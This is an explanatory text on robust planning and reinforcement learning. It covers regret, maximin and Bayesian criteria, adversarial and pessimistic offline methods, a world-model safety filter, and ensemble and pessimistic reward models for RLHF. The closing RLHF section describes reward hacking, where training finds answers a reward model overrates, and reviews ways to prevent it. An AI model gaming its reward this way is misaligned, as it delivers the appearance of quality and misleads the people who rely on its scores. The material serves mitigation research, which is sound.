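A common objection to regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose there is also a ferry that does better when the river is high. Its value rises steadily from 0 at q = 0 to 9 at q = 0.08. The traveller who minimises regret never takes the ferry, but now takes the short road with probability 0.21 instead of 0.625. The ferry raises the best possible return at q = 0.08 from 7 to 9, which increases the regret of taking the short road there. Adding the ferry doesn't change the choices under maximin or the Bayesian average.

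Defenders can reply that the ferry is relevant because it shows what the traveller could have earned. This is reasonable if someone will later judge the decision against the best alternative, but less convincing if the traveller only cares about the money, since a designer can change the choice by listing another action.

Minimizing the worst regret can also lower the guaranteed expected return. Taking the short road with probability 0.625 guarantees only 5.875, compared with 7 for the long road. If a return below 7 would ruin the traveller, this is the wrong rule. A planner can set a minimum, but requiring an expected return of at least 6.5 lowers the probability of taking the short road to 0.28 and raises the worst regret to 2.17.

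The usual objection to Bayesian rules is that someone has to supply the prior. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. Suppose 20 travellers have crossed without a failure. Someone who started with a uniform prior on q from 0 to 1 expects q = 0.045 and takes the short road. A sceptic whose prior is equivalent to 100 crossings with ten failures expects 0.083 and takes the long road. Once 200 travellers have crossed, with four failures, their estimates are 0.025 and 0.047, and both take the short road.

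More data settles such disagreements only if q stays fixed. The planner can also base the prior on other crossings, using a hierarchical model that shares data between similar states. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* recommends hierarchical models when there are few observations per state.

Maximin also requires judgement. Each traveller's choice depends on whether an estimate of q is above 0.05, and someone has to supply that estimate. The Bayesian traveller uses the average q and the maximin traveller uses the highest plausible q, which is often harder to defend when there is little data.

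## Worst-case planning with learned neural models

A maximin planner needs the highest plausible value of q, which nobody can specify when the model is a neural network. The network may have millions of weights and take camera images as its states, so there is no way to list all the networks that fit the data. Those networks don't form a rectangular set either, because changing the weights to make one crossing look worse also changes the predictions for other crossings.

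Planners therefore search for a bad model instead of computing the worst one. The search can miss the true minimum, and the resulting guarantee is then too high to be valid, whereas a rectangular set that combines worst cases that cannot occur together gives a guarantee that is too low but still valid. For example, if q could reach 0.08 but the search finds only 0.04, the planner values the short road at 7.6 instead of 5.2 and takes it.

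Testing a policy against only one kind of attacker can greatly overestimate its worst-case return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy for a simulated walking robot against three kinds of trained attacker. One kind lowered the policy's return from 4,434 to 3,108, and another lowered it to 1,603. A test with only the first kind would have overestimated the worst-case return by a factor of nearly two, and a better attacker might lower the return further.

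### Trained adversaries and randomised simulators

The most direct substitute for an exact minimum is an adversary, a second network trained to lower the agent's return within set limits. Training alternates between the adversary and the agent, which learns to do well against it. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and co-authors trained simulated robots this way, with an adversary that pushed on the robot's body. RAMBO, a method from 2022, uses the learned model itself as the adversary, training it to lower the current policy's value while still fitting the data. Such training may never converge, because each side keeps adapting to the other.

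Training in a randomised simulator avoids this contest. The designer draws a new mass, friction or other parameter for each training run, and the agent learns to do well on average, with the designer's ranges serving as a Bayesian prior. This gives no worst-case guarantee. With q drawn evenly from 0 to 0.08, an agent trained this way takes the short road. Averaging can still work better than training against a badly matched adversary, as it did in Zouitine and colleagues' tests with slow drift.

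Some planners draw several outcomes and plan for the worst of them, but this easily misses rare failures. If a crossing fails with probability q = 0.02, ten sampled crossings include a failure only about 18% of the time.

### Penalties where models disagree

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. It tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates, and no new data arrive to correct them. A common remedy is to train several networks on the same data and distrust them where they disagree. If U(s, a) measures the disagreement, for example as the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, the agent learns from the reduced reward

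r(s, a) − λ U(s, a)

The earliest examples, MOReL and MOPO, date from 2020. MOReL moves the simulated agent to a heavily penalized state that it cannot leave whenever the learned models' predictions disagree by more than a threshold. MOPO subtracts a milder penalty from the reward and simulates only one to five steps at a time.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, work out which uncertainty set each kind of pessimism implies:

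- Methods that allow only actions found in the data treat every other action as if it earned the lowest possible reward forever. They trust the recorded data completely. If the data contain one crossing and it held, the set contains only q = 0.
- Methods with an adversarial model, such as RAMBO, limit the model's average distance from the best-fitting model over the dataset. The adversary can spend this budget unevenly. With an average total variation budget of 0.01, it can completely change the outcome of an action that makes up 1% of the data.
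- Penalties correspond to a soft limit. The adversary may choose any distribution p, but pays α times its KL divergence from the nominal one.

For next-state values V, the soft limit gives

min over p of [ E_p(V) + α D(p‖P̂) ] = −α ln E[ exp(−V/α) ] ≈ E[V] − Var(V)/(2α)

where the averages on the right use the nominal distribution P̂. The last expression looks like an ordinary penalty, but it is a poor approximation for rare disasters. For the short road at q = 0.02 and α = 20, it gives 7.04, just enough to beat the long road. The exact value is 3.53. (The neglected terms are of order 1/α², not 1/α³ as the paper states.) The variance in this formula also measures chance within one model, whereas disagreement between networks largely reflects ignorance of the model. Ni and colleagues accordingly describe ensemble variance as a practical surrogate.

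### Regularisation as robustness

Another group of methods adds a robustness term to the training objective, so that no adversary has to play through extra training runs:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · robustness term

Andam and colleagues study such methods for agents whose observations an attacker can alter slightly. The attacker changes what the agent sees, not the transition model, but the aim is still a high return in the worst case. One common term penalises the agent for changing its action probabilities when its observation shifts within the allowed range. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the average change in total variation is D, the attacker can lower the return by at most

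2D/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000 D, but no return can fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if D is below 1%.

Designers usually choose λ by trial and error and keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues point out that λ then acts as a fixed price for breaking a constraint. They propose stating the constraint directly:

maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J_worst(π) ≤ Δ

where J is the return without an attack, J_worst the return under the worst attack, and Δ the largest acceptable drop. Training raises λ when the estimated drop is too large and lowers it otherwise. A designer can more easily say what drop is acceptable than what λ should be.

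The table compares a fixed λ with an adjusted one for the penalty on changing action probabilities.

| Simulated robot | Fixed λ, no attack | Fixed λ, worst attack | Adjusted λ, no attack | Adjusted λ, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

On Walker2d, adjusting λ lowered the return by 366 without an attack and raised it by 3,465 under the worst attack. On Hopper, it lowered the return by 1,280 without an attack and did not raise it under the worst one. These returns are probably somewhat too high, because Andam and colleagues reported whichever trained agent did best under attack. Testing each method against 2,328 attackers per robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

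The constraint doesn't guarantee its stated limit, because the practical algorithm drops some terms from the bound and estimates others from recent experience. The Hopper agent trained with a 20% tolerance lost 53% of its return under the worst attack, and the Walker2d agent trained with a 10% tolerance lost 33%. (The constraint applies to discounted returns and the tests to whole episodes, so the comparison is rough.)

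### The dispute over pessimism in offline learning

Researchers disagree about whether an offline agent should be pessimistic at all. Pessimism helps protect it from choosing actions whose value it overestimates, but also ties it to the behaviour in the dataset, even if that behaviour was bad.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two slot machines and 100 rounds of play. The dataset covers only the first machine, which pays 1 half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the second. Suppose it instead plays the second machine ten times and returns to the first unless at least six plays pay out. If every payout rate is equally likely, this plan earns about 60 on average, compared with 50 for staying with the first machine. In the worst case, where the second machine never pays, the plan averages 45. A maximin agent compares only worst cases, so it stays with the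 first machine.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the Bayesian criterion to larger problems:

1. Train 100 networks on the dataset and treat each as equally likely to be right.
2. Starting from a recorded situation, draw one network and use it for the whole simulated run.
3. Stop the run if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
4. Train a policy with memory on simulated and recorded runs, without a penalty.

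Using one network throughout a run represents a fixed unknown model, so the policy can learn from experience which network it is facing.

The simulated runs have to be long. When a run stops, the algorithm estimates the rest of the return, and the estimate is often too high. Discounting multiplies that error by γᴴ after H steps, so at γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 8% after 250. NEUBAY's longer runs typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold for stopping a run to the 90th percentile of the recorded data, the average score on the largest benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

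The paper first appeared in December 2025 and covers 33 datasets from simulated robots. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

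A pessimistic method had the highest average score on each of the four benchmarks. NEUBAY had the best mean on seven datasets, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. It did better where the Bayesian argument implies it should, ranking among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it ranked among the best on only three of 15.

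Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped in some cases and hurt in others. On one Hopper dataset it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty tested lowered the average from 43.2 to 12 or less. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference and the largest lowered the average to 57.4. This comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. They also chose settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a real offline agent.

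The results don't isolate the effect of dropping pessimism, because NEUBAY still restrains the agent on many datasets by training more heavily on recorded data. ADM-v2, another method from 2026, combines a penalty with simulated runs of up to 1,000 steps and also performs strongly, so long runs may matter more than the absence of a penalty. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back for safety-critical uses.

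### An adversary inside a world model

LUCID (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains an adversary to produce specific failures, whereas a penalty only marks where the model is unreliable. LUCID's world model is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts a distribution over the next latent state. The adversary is a second network that shifts this distribution.

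Most changes to a latent state don't correspond to anything physically possible, so Seo and Bajcsy limit the adversary. Its shifted distribution must stay within a KL ball around the original prediction and, with high probability, lead to latent states that a separate detector accepts as similar to the training data.

They set the radius of the ball with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to choose a threshold with known coverage. For each held-out run, they find the largest KL divergence between what the model predicted and what the cameras then showed. For 99% coverage with 1,000 runs, the radius is the 991st smallest of these values. With only 50 runs, as in their real-robot experiment, the method can support at most about 98% coverage.

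That coverage applies to new runs that resemble the held-out ones, but a robot that follows a new policy may encounter different situations. Training also enforces the two limits only through penalties, so the adversary can exceed them. An undertrained adversary has the opposite fault and makes the robot look safer than it is.

The first use of LUCID is a safety filter. A value between −1 and 1 measures how well the robot can stay clear of failure against the adversary, and the filter overrides the robot's usual controller when this value is zero or below. Seo and Bajcsy also bound what a filter loses by ignoring the adversary. In the worst case, the nominal safety policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

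2 · min( 1, √2 · γ√ε/(1 − γ) )

where ε is the KL radius. This has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the simulation lemma's two, because the safety value stays between −1 and 1 and doesn't grow with the horizon. But no two safety values can differ by more than 2, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.00005. It also requires the true model to be in the set.

Seo and Bajcsy tested the filters on a simulated car with random pushes, where they could calculate the true worst case. The failure rate was 21.8% with the nominal filter, 3.4% with a filter that used the worst of ten samples, and 2.1% with LUCID. LUCID wrongly flagged 2% of safe states as unsafe. Doubling the radius of its set raised this to 73%, and removing the detector raised it to 76%. Halving the radius raised the share of unsafe states it missed from 7% to 27%.

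In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another without knowing the block's mass, friction or bounciness, which changed from run to run. These are the results with one of the controllers:

| Safety filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 54% |
| nominal | 45% | 54% |
| worst of several samples | 46% | 50% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |
| LUCID without the detector | 0% | 43% |

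The nominal filter used a world model trained on the same randomised physics, but averaging over its predictions gave no protection. LUCID also helped when the physics never changed and the uncertainty came only from the camera view and the learned model. In that setting, LUCID failed 18% of the time, compared with 39% for the nominal filter.

In another test, this caution mostly turned failures into unfinished tasks. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physics settings, without a filter and with LUCID. LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11%, but the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 20% to 55%. Successes hardly changed, at 33% without a filter and 34% with LUCID.

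On a real robot arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, the filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. When the robot used LUCID to choose among eight candidate actions, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%, though with only 20 trials per method. Choosing by the nominal predictions did not improve the success rate. LUCID can't prepare a robot for outcomes that the world model never learned to represent, so it depends on training data that include failures.

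### The lowest score from several reward models

The same problem arises with rewards when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. The transitions are known, because each new word is added to the text, but the reward model is only an estimate. Training finds answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version.

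The maximin version trains several reward models and gives each answer the lowest of their scores. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. How often that holds depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 20% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five overrate it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all share the same flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, all five overrate it in 20% of cases and taking the minimum doesn't help.

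The minimum can also penalise good answers. If five models have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below the true reward. This does no harm if the errors are equally large for every answer, but if they are larger for unusual answers, good unusual answers can rank below worse ordinary ones.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, place the minimum and the average on one scale. An adversary that pays β times the KL divergence for changing the weights on K equally weighted models produces the score

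−β ln [ (1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) ]

This formula approaches the average for large β and the minimum for small β. If eight models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, the average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.68 at β = 0.2.

A common shortcut takes the average score and subtracts the variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.2 this gives −1.18, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate more about the shape of the distribution than its variance from so few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models. Their paper contains no experiments, but it cites earlier findings that using the minimum can work worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

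*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum across models to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. The reward is instead implicit in how much more likely training has made an answer. Human comparisons determine these rewards only up to a constant for each question, so scores from different models aren't directly comparable. The paper's method therefore subtracts a baseline for each question before taking the minimum.

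*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of a related method, PET, which trains one pessimistic reward model instead of taking the minimum of several. For each question, PET samples several answers and lowers the highest score among them relative to the score of a reference answer, while requiring the reward model to still fit the human comparisons. This approximates the worst case over all reward models that fit the data reasonably well.

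On a summarisation task, Xu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several generated summaries. The chosen summary beat a human-written one in 32.0% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model and in 39.2% with PET. They also trained a language model on PET's scores without the usual KL penalty. The trained model diverged far from the original but still generally matched or beat other current methods.

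PET adds a training stage and requires choosing how much weight to give the human comparisons. If the weight is too low, the reward model underrates good answers and the language model learns to avoid them. Xu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty has a similar fault because it penalizes some answers far from the data too much and others too little. Their theoretical guarantee compares PET only with policies that the dataset covers, so PET could still miss better answers elsewhere.
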